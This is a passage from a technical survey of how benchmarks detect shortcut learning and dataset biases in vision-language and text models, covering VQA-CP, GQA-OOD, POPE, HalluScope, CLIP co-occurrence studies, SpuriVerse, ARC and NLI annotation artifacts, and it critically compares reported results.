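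The keyword is the word after the question's opening phrase that has the highest PMI with the right answer. In "what colour is the banana?", it is "banana". The researchers chose key objects in the same way. They then grouped the questions by each shortcut in turn and applied GQA-OOD's entropy and tail rules with the same thresholds.

VQA-VS requires retraining, but only once. It pools the VQA v2 training and validation questions and randomly assigns 70% to training, 5% to validation and 25% to the test set, so a model has to train on this particular training set. The model then receives one ordinary score and nine scores on hard subsets.

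UpDn scored 65.20% on the ordinary test and averaged 46.80% on the nine hard sets. Its lowest score was 32.43%, on the question-type set, and its highest was 56.92%, on the set that combines question type, keyword and key object. LXMERT scored higher than UpDn on all nine, averaging 53.70%.

The methods designed for VQA-CP did poorly on VQA-VS. One of them, LMH, targets the link between question type and answer. Adding it to UpDn raised the VQA-CP score from 41.57% to 52.01%. On VQA-VS, it raised the score by less than a point on the question-type set and by even less on the two picture-only sets. It lowered the scores on the other six sets and cut the ordinary score from 65.20% to 56.89%.

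The researchers also made a variant of LMH that targets everything a question-only network can learn. It improved results on five sets, all involving keywords, but did worse than UpDn on the question-type set. A variant that targets what an image-only network can learn did not improve results on any of them. Each method's results thus depended on how its designers described the shortcut in advance.

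SSL, a method that trains UpDn on mismatched pairs of questions and pictures, raised the VQA-CP score further, to 57.59%, but scored below UpDn on all nine hard sets. This result depended on which validation questions were used to choose the version of each model to test. With ordinary validation questions, SSL's average was 1.18 points below UpDn's. With hard ones, it was 0.26 points above. GQA-OOD supplies hard validation questions so that nobody has to tune on the test set. The VQA-VS paper objects that such questions still reveal in advance how the data will change, which a real user of the model would not know.

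The nine scores are not independent. About 79% of the questions in the question-type set are also in the key-object set, so a method that improves one score will tend to improve the other. The designers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the shortcuts. They also had only 81 kinds of object to work with, so the picture-based groups are coarse.

### Why do the benchmarks disagree about bias-reduction methods?

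The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding each method to a model. The VQA-CP changes come from Dancette and colleagues, except SSL's, which comes from *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*.

| Method | VQA-CP v2 | GQA-OOD tail | VQA-CE counterexamples | VQA-VS, average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | +4.49 | −6.4 | −1.66 | −3.92 |
| LM or LMH | +12.31 | −9.9 | +0.35 | −0.95 |
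| LMH+CSS | +19.21 | not tested | +0.45 | not tested |
| Random-image penalty | +15.63 | not tested | +0.50 | not tested |
| SSL | +16.02 | not tested | not tested | −1.18 |

The base model is UpDn throughout, except for RUBi on VQA-VS, where it is an older model, S-MRL. LMH is LM with an additional penalty, which Kervadec and colleagues left out on GQA because they got better results without it.

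Results on the two benchmarks differ most clearly for LM, which scored 52.0% on VQA-CP, the highest in Kervadec and colleagues' comparison, but only 32.2% on the GQA-OOD tail, against 42.1% for UpDn alone. During training, LM combines the main model's predictions with those of a simple predictor based only on how common each answer is for a given kind of question. The main model therefore gains little by learning those frequencies itself. Researchers remove the simple predictor before the test. This works well when common training answers are poor guesses in the test, as on VQA-CP. In GQA-OOD, the training set keeps its natural answer frequencies, and the model lacks information about them that it still needs.

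A variation on RUBi supports this explanation. RUBi uses a question-only network in place of the simple predictor. When Kervadec and colleagues kept that network at test time instead of removing it, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 49.4% on the head, as expected, but also from 35.7% to 42.1% on the tail. The question-only network had learned something useful for rare answers too.

A smaller gap between splits is not always an improvement. LM reduced UpDn's gap on GQA-OOD from 7.0 to 3.7 points only because head accuracy fell even more than tail accuracy. On VQA-CE, LMH+CSS, which adds artificially altered training items to LMH, gained 0.45 points on the counterexamples and lost 14.61 on the easy set. *Towards Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022) criticises earlier work for treating a small difference between VQA v2 and VQA-CP scores as proof of robustness, because this rewards methods that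 sacrifice ordinary accuracy. It instead compares each method with its own base model on both datasets.

The benchmarks sometimes agree. GenB, the method introduced in *Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022), improved on UpDn on both GQA-OOD and VQA-CP, and had the best counterexample score in the paper's VQA-CE comparison. The paper also reports that RUBi, LMH and CSS all fell below UpDn on GQA-OOD. Improving on several hard sets without losing accuracy elsewhere is much stronger evidence that a method has reduced a shortcut than improving on VQA-CP alone.

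### Newer models on the hard subsets

Language priors still affect recent models. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) reports that, in tests of five vision-language models, strong text priors were associated with more errors and could override what the picture showed. *Chimera* (2025) compares the accuracy of 15 models when shown the real picture and when shown a blank one. It estimates the language-only shortcut at about 15% in open models and finds it slightly weaker in larger ones. Neither result comes from the subsets described here.

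*OAD-Promoter* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GQA-OOD to test systems that turn the picture into captions and pass these to a language model along with a few examples. With GPT-4 as the language model, the paper's own system scored 50.21%, below the 54.6% that LXMERT had reached overall in 2020. The comparison is weak evidence about shortcut reliance, because LXMERT had trained on GQA and captions can omit the detail needed to answer a question. The paper also doesn't give separate head and tail scores, so the gap between them can't be examined.

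*FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) tested PaliGemma-3B, a Google model with about 3 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning it on the VQA v2 training set. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 54.42% to 86.29% on the full validation set and from 30.68% to 71.73% on the VQA-CE counterexamples. The researchers used the validation set to choose the best version of the model, which may have inflated the fine-tuned scores a little, but UpDn scored only 33.91% on the same counterexamples.

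These figures also imply that PaliGemma's accuracy on the rest of the validation set is about 64.4% before fine-tuning and 92.4% after. The gap between the other questions and the counterexamples therefore shrank from about 34 points to 21. UpDn's gap is 42 points. If the gap measured only reliance on rules learned from VQA v2, it should have been small before fine-tuning on that dataset and larger afterwards. Some of the rules may also hold in PaliGemma's pretraining data, since rackets go with tennis almost everywhere. But the 34-point gap before fine-tuning also fits the simpler explanation that many counterexamples are just harder questions.

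## Do image models rely on which things usually appear together?

A model can also use one object in a picture as a shortcut for predicting another. Streets usually contain cars, so a model can often report a car correctly after recognising only the street. Researchers test for this with pictures that lack the expected object or show an object in an unusual place. Models generally make more mistakes on such pictures, but some of these mistakes occur because the labels are wrong or the pictures are harder for other reasons.

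### POPE: asking about objects that are not there

In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) studied cases where a model reports an object that is not in the picture. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object.

In captions written by four models of the time, an average of 42% to 55% of the objects that a model invented were among the ten most common kinds in COCO. If the models had invented all 80 COCO kinds equally often, the share would have been 12.5%. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten kinds that most often accompany dining tables. These models had learned to follow instructions from data built mostly on COCO, so the COCO counts describe part of their training fairly well.

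The benchmark that Li and colleagues then made, POPE, replaces captions with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It has 500 COCO pictures with six questions each. Three questions are about objects that the annotators marked and three are about objects that they did not. There are three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen:

- **Random:** any three absent objects.
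- **Popular:** the three absent objects that are most common in the whole dataset.
- **Adversarial:** the three absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in this picture.

For a photograph of a laptop and a keyboard, a question with the answer "no" might be about a giraffe in the random version, a car in the popular one and a mouse in the adversarial one. Each version has 1,500 of these questions and 1,500 with the answer "yes". The "yes" questions are the same in all three, so any difference in accuracy between versions comes from the "no" questions.

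In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) ran 17 newer models on POPE. One model, InternVL2.5-26B, correctly answered 1,402 of the 1,500 "yes" questions. It wrongly answered "yes" to 60 of the "no" questions (4%) in the random version, 229 (15%) in the popular version and 361 (24%) in the adversarial version. Its overall accuracy fell by only 10 points, from 94.7% in the random version to 84.7% in the adversarial one, because the "yes" questions, which make up half of each version, stayed the same.

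The rise is large, but it is hard to use as a measure of reliance. InternVL2.5-78B, a larger model in the same family, had 12, 68 and 112 false alarms. As with the gaps on VQA-CP and GQA-OOD, the comparison depends on the measure. From the random to the adversarial version, the 78B model's false alarms rose by 100 and the 26B model's by 301, but that was a ninefold increase for the 78B model and a sixfold increase for the 26B model. The 78B model also missed 254 objects that were present, compared with 98 for the 26B model. It answers "yes" less often overall, which lowers its false alarms whatever their cause.

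The most extreme of the 2023 models, MultiModal-GPT, answered "yes" to almost every question, so it scored 50% on all three versions and had no split gap. InstructBLIP, the best model in that comparison, fell from 88.7% to 81.4% to 74.4% across the three versions.

The popular version always uses the most common absent objects, so it repeats the same few kinds. If those kinds tend to be small or half hidden in photographs, a model will make more mistakes about them even if frequency has no effect on its answers.

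### How many of the absent objects were really absent?

An object that usually appears with the others in a picture is more likely to be there, so it is also more likely to be there but missed by the annotators. For *RePOPE*, two people rechecked the 500 pictures. They found that COCO's annotators had missed people behind glass, chairs hidden behind a tennis player and a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Other cases were unclear, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

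| "No" questions | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object was present after all | 0.3% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Unclear | 1.3% | 4.4% | 7.3% |
| Wrong or unclear | 1.6% | 7.0% | 9.5% |
| InternVL2.5-26B false alarms, old labels | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 229 of 1,500 (15.3%) | 361 of 1,500 (24.1%) |
| InternVL2.5-26B false alarms, new labels | 111 of 1,615 (6.9%) | 216 of 1,534 (14.1%) | 317 of 1,497 (21.2%) |

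POPE's label problems increase with the intended difficulty of its splits. With new labels, the difference between the random and adversarial false-alarm rates shrinks from 20 points to 14.

A second change also affects that comparison. About 139 of the old "yes" questions turned out to be "no" questions, for example because the "motorcycle" was a scooter. These questions are the same in all three versions and add the same false alarms to each, so we can set them aside. The totals in the table imply between 51 and 111 false alarms on them. Anywhere in that range, the difference on the "no" questions whose labels the recheck confirmed is a little over 15 points. Label problems therefore explain about a quarter of this model's 20-point rise, and the rest needs another explanation.

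The new labels also changed how the models ranked by F1, POPE's main score, which combines how many of the present objects a model finds with how often its "yes" is right. Averaged over the three versions, InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first place to tenth, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. Neuhaus and Hein trace this mainly to the questions originally labeled "yes", where 9.3% of the labels were wrong and another 13.8% were unclear. Under the wrong labels, models got credit for saying "yes" to objects that were not there.

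### HalluScope: choosing the absent object by PMI

POPE's adversarial version uses raw co-occurrence counts, which favour objects that are common everywhere. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, used PMI instead, which favours objects tied to the particular scene. Their benchmark, HalluScope, gives each candidate object c a score for a picture by adding up its PMI with every object s in the picture and ignoring negative values:

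score(c) = Σₛ max(PMI(c, s), 0).

The first question is about the highest-scoring object that is absent from the image. In a photograph of a baseball game showing a bat, a belt, sunglasses, a person and a chair, that object was a baseball cap. The second question is about an object that is present (the bat), and the third is about a random absent object (a statue). The fourth is worded as if the cap were there: "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" To answer correctly, the model has to reject that premise.

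HalluScope has two subsets of 3,000 pictures, one with COCO's object labels as candidates and the other with objects that a detection model found. The table gives the results for the first subset.

| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Likely absent object | Question with a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
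| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the models' vision is good enough, since they do well in the first two columns, and that the errors in the third come from learned co-occurrence. The second conclusion is weaker. A model needs very little vision to tell that a baseball game has no statue in it, but it needs more to rule out a cap, particularly if the batter is wearing something similar. In another of the paper's examples, the picture shows a shopping bag and the right answer is that there is no handbag. A model may well answer "yes" because the two look alike.

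The PMI values come from the COCO pictures, not from these five models' training data, so the result depends on the assumption that much the same objects appear together in both. Qwen2-VL-7B, which did best on absent but likely objects, was also used to build the test. When the detection software was unsure whether an object was present, the researchers asked Qwen2-VL-7B and discarded the candidate if it answered "yes". That would have removed some of the questions on which Qwen2-VL-7B was most likely to say that an absent object was present.

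The last column shows that a misleading question causes more errors than a likely object alone. It can't show how many of those errors are due to the wording, because HalluScope has no false-premise questions about random objects. LLaVA-1.5-7B might also have described the logo on a statue if asked about one.

The researchers also fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B to prefer answers that fit the picture. Its accuracy, averaged over both subsets, rose from 58.5% to 76.5% for objects that were likely but absent, and fell from 94.9% to 87.4% for objects that were present. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model answering "no" more often.

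### Objects in unusual surroundings

POPE and HalluScope test for one kind of mistake, in which a model reports an absent object because the things that usually appear with it are present. A model that relies on those things should also miss an object when it appears without them. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) tests for both mistakes, using hard positives, which show the object without its usual context (cows on pavement), and hard negatives, which show the context without the object (a street with no cars).

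They find these pictures automatically, using COCO annotations that also outline "stuff" such as grass, sky and road. For an object Y and a possible context C, they calculate

A(C, Y) = average of [area of C − area of Y], over training pictures that contain Y.

Something counts as a context cue for an object if, in the average picture containing the object, it covers more of the picture than the object does by over 5 percentage points. For example, if grass covers 40% of the average cow picture and cows cover 15%, the difference is 25 points, so grass is a cue for cows. Size matters because a cue is only useful as a shortcut if it is easier to detect than the object, and larger things usually are. A picture with cows is a hard positive if every cue for cows is absent or very small. A picture without cows is a hard negative if at least one cue for cows is large.

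Their second definition uses the gist of the scene. They convert each picture's five captions into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and compare it with the average for training pictures that contain the object. A picture that contains the object but has low similarity to this average is a hard positive, and one that lacks the object but has high similarity is a hard negative.

A picture can be a hard positive under one definition but not the other. A photograph of cows on pavement is a hard positive only under the first, because there is no grass but the captions are about cows. A photograph of a giraffe with some white cows in the field behind it is a hard positive only under the second, because there is grass but the captions are about the giraffe.

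Madras and Zemel trained a classifier for each of 171 kinds of object and stuff. Nearly all of the classifiers did worse on hard positives than on positives in general, and worse on hard negatives than on negatives in general. They then kept the 12 objects with the largest differences as a benchmark, so the size of the effect on that benchmark is a poor guide to its size for a typical object.

They also tried training methods that use labels marking which pictures have the usual context. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random picture with the object higher than a random one without it.

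| Hard pictures defined by | Ordinary training | Best method told the context |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurring larger objects | 0.865 | 0.911 |
| Gist of the scene | 0.826 | 0.849 |
| Planted backgrounds (Waterbirds) | 0.691 | 0.929 |

Researchers made Waterbirds by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds, so the context is a single feature that the method is given exactly. The gain there is about five times as large as with co-occurring objects and ten times as large as with gist. Success on pasted backgrounds therefore mostly shows that a method reduces reliance on that particular kind of shortcut.

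For the cows on pavement, the ordinary classifier gave the label "cow" a probability of about 0.6%, and the best training method raised this to about 50%. For the cows behind the giraffe, with plenty of grass around, the same method lowered the probability from about 74% to 25%. In general, methods that did better on hard pictures did worse on easy ones. Some hard positives are also difficult for reasons unrelated to context, such as a "car" that is a tiny toy on a living-room shelf.

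### Models trained on web captions

Madras and Zemel trained their classifiers on the same dataset that supplied the counts. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from hundreds of millions of captioned web images, and many later systems use it as their visual component. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the best match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on that particular task.

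Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied how much a model's performance on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in its training data. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and counted each one in web datasets of 3 million to 400 million images. Their main count includes an image only if the caption contains the word and an image-tagging model also finds the concept in the picture. Checking both matters because captions and pictures often don't match. In one dataset, 36% of the pairs had no concept in common.

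Average accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the count, so each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency added roughly the same number of points. To test whether this was because common concepts have more training images that closely resemble the test images, the researchers removed the 50 million most similar images from a training set of 200 million and trained again. Accuracy fell substantially, but the trend remained.

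The "Let It Wag!" test set has 130,000 images of the 290 concepts that were rarest across the training datasets, among them eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, a standard 1,000-class test, with gaps of up to 20 points. The gap was smaller for the larger models, and among these, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 points on "Let It Wag!".

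This gap is not evidence of a shortcut, because a model that has hardly ever seen a wormsnake may just not know what one looks like. The classes also differ from ImageNet's, and telling a tropical kingbird from similar birds would be hard even with plenty of examples. The main lesson for the study of co-occurrence is that a model could fail on a rare pair only because it never learned one of the two words.

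Qu and Xie guard against this by using PMI, which can be low even for a pair of common words. Muffin and rifle score −23.0 in their captions, and breakfast and banana −17.9. (Even high values are negative because their formula divides by the number of distinct words instead of the number of captions. This shifts every value by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged.)

They built their main test in four steps:

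1. Take pairs in which one word names an ImageNet class, such as "banana", and the other, the accessory, does not. Include pairs that never occur together in the captions.
2. Use a language model to discard accessories that cannot be drawn, such as "success".
3. Have the language model write a one-sentence caption containing both words.
4. Give the caption to an image generator and ask CLIP which ImageNet class the picture shows.

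This produced about 200,000 images. CLIP was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5% of images with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. A correlation this high must be based on averages over many images with similar PMI, because CLIP's answer to any one image is either right or wrong. Average accuracy rises very regularly with PMI, but PMI is a poor predictor of whether CLIP will get a particular image right.

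The image generator is a possible weak point because it was also trained on captioned images and may draw a muffin balanced on a rifle less faithfully than a banana at breakfast. Qu and Xie judged the unusual images to be realistic, but they list this possible weakness among their limitations. Their test with objects pasted onto real photographs depends less on the generator, which supplied only the small added object. That test still showed a gap of 10 points, even though the main object was as easy to see with an unlikely companion as with a likely one, except where the pasted object covered it.

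| Test | Model | Correlation with PMI | Gap between top and bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | CLIP | 0.97 | 14 points |
| Photographs with a pasted object | CLIP | 0.75 | 10 points |
| TextVQA | LLaVA with LAION-trained CLIP | 0.70 | 15 points |
| VQA v2, open-ended | LLaVA with LAION-trained CLIP | 0.62 | 15 points |
| VQA v2, yes/no | LLaVA with LAION-trained CLIP | 0.80 | 4 points |
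| TextVQA | LLaVA with OpenAI's CLIP | 0.76 | 10 points |
| VQA v2, open-ended | LLaVA with OpenAI's CLIP | 0.73 | 13 points |

Larger versions of CLIP narrowed the gap on the generated images only slightly, from 14.8 points for the smallest of four models to 13.4 for the largest. Training on photographs with pasted objects taught CLIP to handle pasted objects, but not unlikely pairs in general. It cut the gap on such photographs from 10 points to 1, but on the generated images it left the link with PMI about as strong as training on unedited photographs did.

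The lower rows of the table concern LLaVA, which joins a CLIP image encoder to a language model and answers questions about pictures. TextVQA questions require reading text in the image. In these tests, Qu and Xie averaged the PMI of all word pairs in the question and its right answer. They attribute the correlation to CLIP, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence from CLIP alone. A low PMI here often means that the right answer is unusual for the question, as in the tail of GQA-OOD, and the language model could have learned the same associations from text. Swapping one CLIP encoder for another does not rule this out, because the type of language model stayed the same. Results were similar with OpenAI's encoder, whose training data is secret. This could mean that web datasets share the same common pairs, as Qu and Xie suggest, or that the language model is responsible.

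They also found that LLaVA answered "yes" more often when the words in a question had a high PMI. They measured this only on questions where "yes" was correct, so the pattern could reflect better recognition of familiar pairs. POPE also includes questions where "no" is correct, and on these, models sometimes wrongly answered "yes" about likely objects that were absent.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

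In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on real, unedited photographs. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, splits photographs of 45 kinds of animal into two groups, one with the animal's usual background and one with a plausible but less usual one. The photographs come from iNaturalist, an app for recording wildlife, and the researchers manually removed poor or ambiguous ones (*SwordBench*, 2026). A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass.

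CLIP models of different designs and with different training data all did worse on the unusual backgrounds, while models trained on ImageNet were much less affected. This was surprising because many researchers had considered CLIP more robust, based on test sets that, as Wang and colleagues point out, were built around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. CounterAnimal has the opposite slant, and *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes it as designed to challenge CLIP, so neither kind of test set gives a neutral comparison. Wang and colleagues also found that larger models and better training data reduced the problem.

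*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* found that gaps of more than 5 points between the two groups remained in the models it examined even with the background removed. The background therefore doesn't explain the whole drop, and the photographs must differ in other ways too. For example, a polar bear on grass may be dirtier, further away or in a different pose from one on snow. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) avoids this problem with a benchmark that puts each of 33 kinds of object on the same set of generated backgrounds, including snow, desert and water.

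### SpuriVerse: starting from the errors

All these tests begin with a suspected pattern and then look for errors. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, worked in the other direction:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and collected its 11,225 errors.
2. They asked GPT-4o which errors a misleading cue could explain, and what the cue was. This left 1,717. Human reviewers accepted 194 of them.
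3. For each of the 194, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. The right answer was the same in all 20.
4. They kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate with the cue. This left 124.

In one case, the image shows a person holding an umbrella on a sunny day, and the question is about the weather. The umbrella suggests rain, and ten images without it show whether the umbrella caused a wrong answer.

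With only ten images per group, a model that is right 70% of the time with or without the cue would show a 30-point drop by chance in about one case in nine. If the three models' errors are independent, at least one would show such a drop in nearly 60 of the 194 cases even if no cue had any effect. The actual number was 124, so most of the cues probably mislead at least one model, but the list is likely to contain some false positives.

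Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models. On the 124 original questions, the best scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% means little because the questions are its earlier mistakes, but the other models' low scores show that models from different companies tend to choose the same wrong answers, although a mislabelled question would have the same effect. On the generated images with the cue, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

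This method finds patterns that nobody would have thought to count. Only about a third of the 124 cases involve objects that usually appear together, such as ski poles and skiing. In a slightly larger group, the model answers according to the most eye-catching thing in the picture. But nobody has checked how often the cue and the wrong answer occurred together in training, and outsiders cannot check this for GPT-4o. So SpuriVerse can show that an umbrella misleads a model, but not that the model learned this from pictures of umbrellas in the rain.

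Warning GPT-4o to look out for misleading features raised its score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered its score on ordinary questions by about two points. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images with misleading cues raised its score from 35.2% to 78.4% on original questions with cues it had not seen in training, but lowered its score on ordinary questions from 81.2% to 67.2%.

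Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that part of models' ordinary accuracy comes from shortcuts. But as with some methods on VQA-CP, the model could have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which was wrong in every training example. Adding ordinary questions to the training data makes avoiding that answer less useful, and the gain did shrink. The model then scored 64.8% on the held-out cases, which is still a large improvement, and 74.5% on ordinary questions, which is a smaller loss.

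## How do designers find exploitable patterns in question text?

The wording of a question can give away its answer, whether or not it comes with a picture. Designers first looked for such clues by counting words. Later they trained models to guess answers from incomplete information, which reveals patterns that word counts miss. But if designers then remove the questions a model guesses correctly, the remaining set may be hard only because it targets that model's weaknesses.

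### Science questions that simple programs get wrong

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, collected 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school tests for pupils aged about 8 to 13. To find the ones that word matching could not answer, they ran two simple programs on every question:

- **The retrieval solver** combines the question with each option in turn and searches a web collection of about 50 billion words for the best-matching sentence. It picks the option with the highest search score.
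- **The PMI solver** measures how strongly the words and short phrases in the question are associated with those in each option, based on how often they occur within ten words of each other. It picks the option with the highest average PMI.

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) is split into two sets. The Challenge Set contains the 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong, and the Easy Set contains the other 5,197.

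One Easy question asks which property of air a barometer measures. Many web sentences state the answer, and "barometer" and "pressure" have a high PMI. A Challenge question asks which property of a mineral you can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but no sentence in the collection says so, and "mineral" is more strongly associated with wrong options such as "hardness".

| Program | Easy | Challenge |
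|---|---|---|
| Retrieval solver | 74.48% | 1.02% |
| PMI solver | 77.82% | 2.03% |
| Retrieval solver, different text collection | 62.55% | 20.26% |
| BiDAF | 50.11% | 26.54% |
| TableILP | 36.15% | 26.97% |
| DGEM | 58.97% | 27.11% |
| Random guessing | 25.02% | 25.02% |

The first two Challenge scores are close to zero by design. None of the other programs, including the neural networks BiDAF and DGEM, did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set. However, nearly all of them began by retrieving sentences much as the retrieval solver does, so they shared its weaknesses. TableILP, which looks up facts in tables instead, scored only 9 points lower on the Challenge Set than on the Easy Set, although its Easy score is also low.

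The two sets have almost the same mix of school grades, so the Challenge questions are not simply meant for older pupils. The relevant information is also available. Clark and colleagues released a collection of 14 million science sentences and estimated that it mentions knowledge relevant to about 95% of the Challenge questions. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) also found that the collection often contains enough supporting text, even when a simple search returns irrelevant sentences.

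Researchers still use the Challenge Set, for example in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026). It contains science questions that two simple programs missed in 2018. A current model may have learned different associations from different text, so for that model the set is mainly a collection of harder science questions.

### Words that give away the label

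In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suspected that crowd workers had relied on habits when writing hypotheses. They calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word in the hypotheses and each label, adding 100 to every count so that rare words would not dominate. "Nobody", "no" and "sleeping" were associated with contradiction, the last because someone asleep is not doing whatever the premise describes. "Animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment,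 and words such as "tall" and "sad", which add a detail the premise does not mention, with neutral. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which gave "animals outdoors" as an example of entailment for a premise about two dogs in a field.

Even the most frequent of the top five contradiction words in SNLI appears in only 3.2% of the contradictions, so the researchers trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. They then called the test items it got right Easy and the rest Hard. DIIN, the best of three models that used both premise and hypothesis, scored 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it scored 87.6% on Easy items and 64.1% on Hard ones.

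Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on these clues. But a model that used only the clues the classifier found would score close to zero on the Hard items, and DIIN answered more than two-thirds of SNLI's Hard items correctly. DIIN's 21-point gap is an upper limit on what those clues contributed only if the Hard items are no harder in other ways, which nobody tested.

Deleting the Easy items may not solve the problem. If a designer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word will appear mostly in neutral and entailment items, and a model can learn that "no" rules out contradiction. The deletion would also remove examples that teach valid inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. Researchers disagree about whether every link between a word and a label should count as a shortcut.

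*HypoNLI* (2020) extends the search from single words to phrases, including phrases with gaps. In one of its hard items, the hypothesis mentions a gentleman with "no" chest hair who wrangles "his way" through a toilet seat. In the training data, "no" occurs with the contradiction label 82.7% of the time and "his way" with the neutral label 82.4% of the time, but the correct label for this item is entailment.

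Hypotheses written by language models contain clues to the label, as those written by crowd workers do. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the model-written hypotheses, without the premises, also do well. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models write in similar ways.

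### Sentences with little gender association

Designers can also use counts to remove a pattern and see whether the behaviour it supposedly explains disappears. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, did this with a method called UnStereoEval. They counted words in the Pile, a public collection of text used to train several language models, and gave each word w a gender score:

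δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he").

A positive score means the word leans towards "she". A sentence's score is whichever of its word scores is furthest from zero. The sentence passes if that score is no further from zero than a chosen limit, such as 0.65.

The researchers chose 500 words with scores near zero and had ChatGPT write new sentences that combined each word with "he" or "she". They then made a second version of each sentence with the other pronoun, and discarded pairs that sounded unnatural or exceeded the limit. A model counts as neutral on a pair if it assigns neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other.

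The 28 tested models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the pairs. On the shortest sentences, applying the 0.65 limit changed a model's score by at most 1.33 points. Strong associations between individual words and a gender therefore explain little of the preference.

The test can also count a model as biased simply for reproducing how often each pronoun appears in its training text. PMI adjusts for how common each pronoun is, so a score of zero means only that the word occurs with "he" and "she" in the usual ratio. If "he" is twice as common as "she" in the training text, a word with a score of zero will occur near "he" twice as often as near "she". A model that reproduced this ratio exactly would count as biased, because 2 is above the 1.65 threshold.

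This may be one reason why the models favoured the male version by more than 40 percentage points on two older sets of sentences about occupations. It cannot explain all the results, because on the shortest new sentences MPT-30B favoured "she" by 58 points and Mixtral-8x7B favoured "he" by 52.

### Patterns that no single word carries

Sometimes a pattern is spread over so many words that removing the most obvious ones hardly weakens it. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited a popular collection of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake news articles, on which classifiers routinely score above 0.98 F1. All the real articles came from Reuters, and the fake ones came from other outlets.

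A classifier given only the subject label, such as "worldnews", achieved an F1 of 1.000 because real and fake articles never share a subject label. The word "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In a random split, 19.4% of the test articles were exact copies of training articles.

Verma removed the subject labels, the agency's name and the duplicates, but the F1 score of a simple word-based classifier fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Also deleting the 1,000 most informative words lowered it only to 0.926. The remaining clue was the publishers' general style, which is hard to remove from an article.

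When tested on LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims, the classifiers ranked true and false statements little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.57. They had been trained on full articles, so some loss was likely anyway. A more direct comparison used training and test articles from the same collection but on different topics. DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, did better than the word-based classifier on the random split, but its performance fell more than twice as much on new topics because it had learned the shortcut more thoroughly.

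### AFLite: removing whatever a simple classifier can predict

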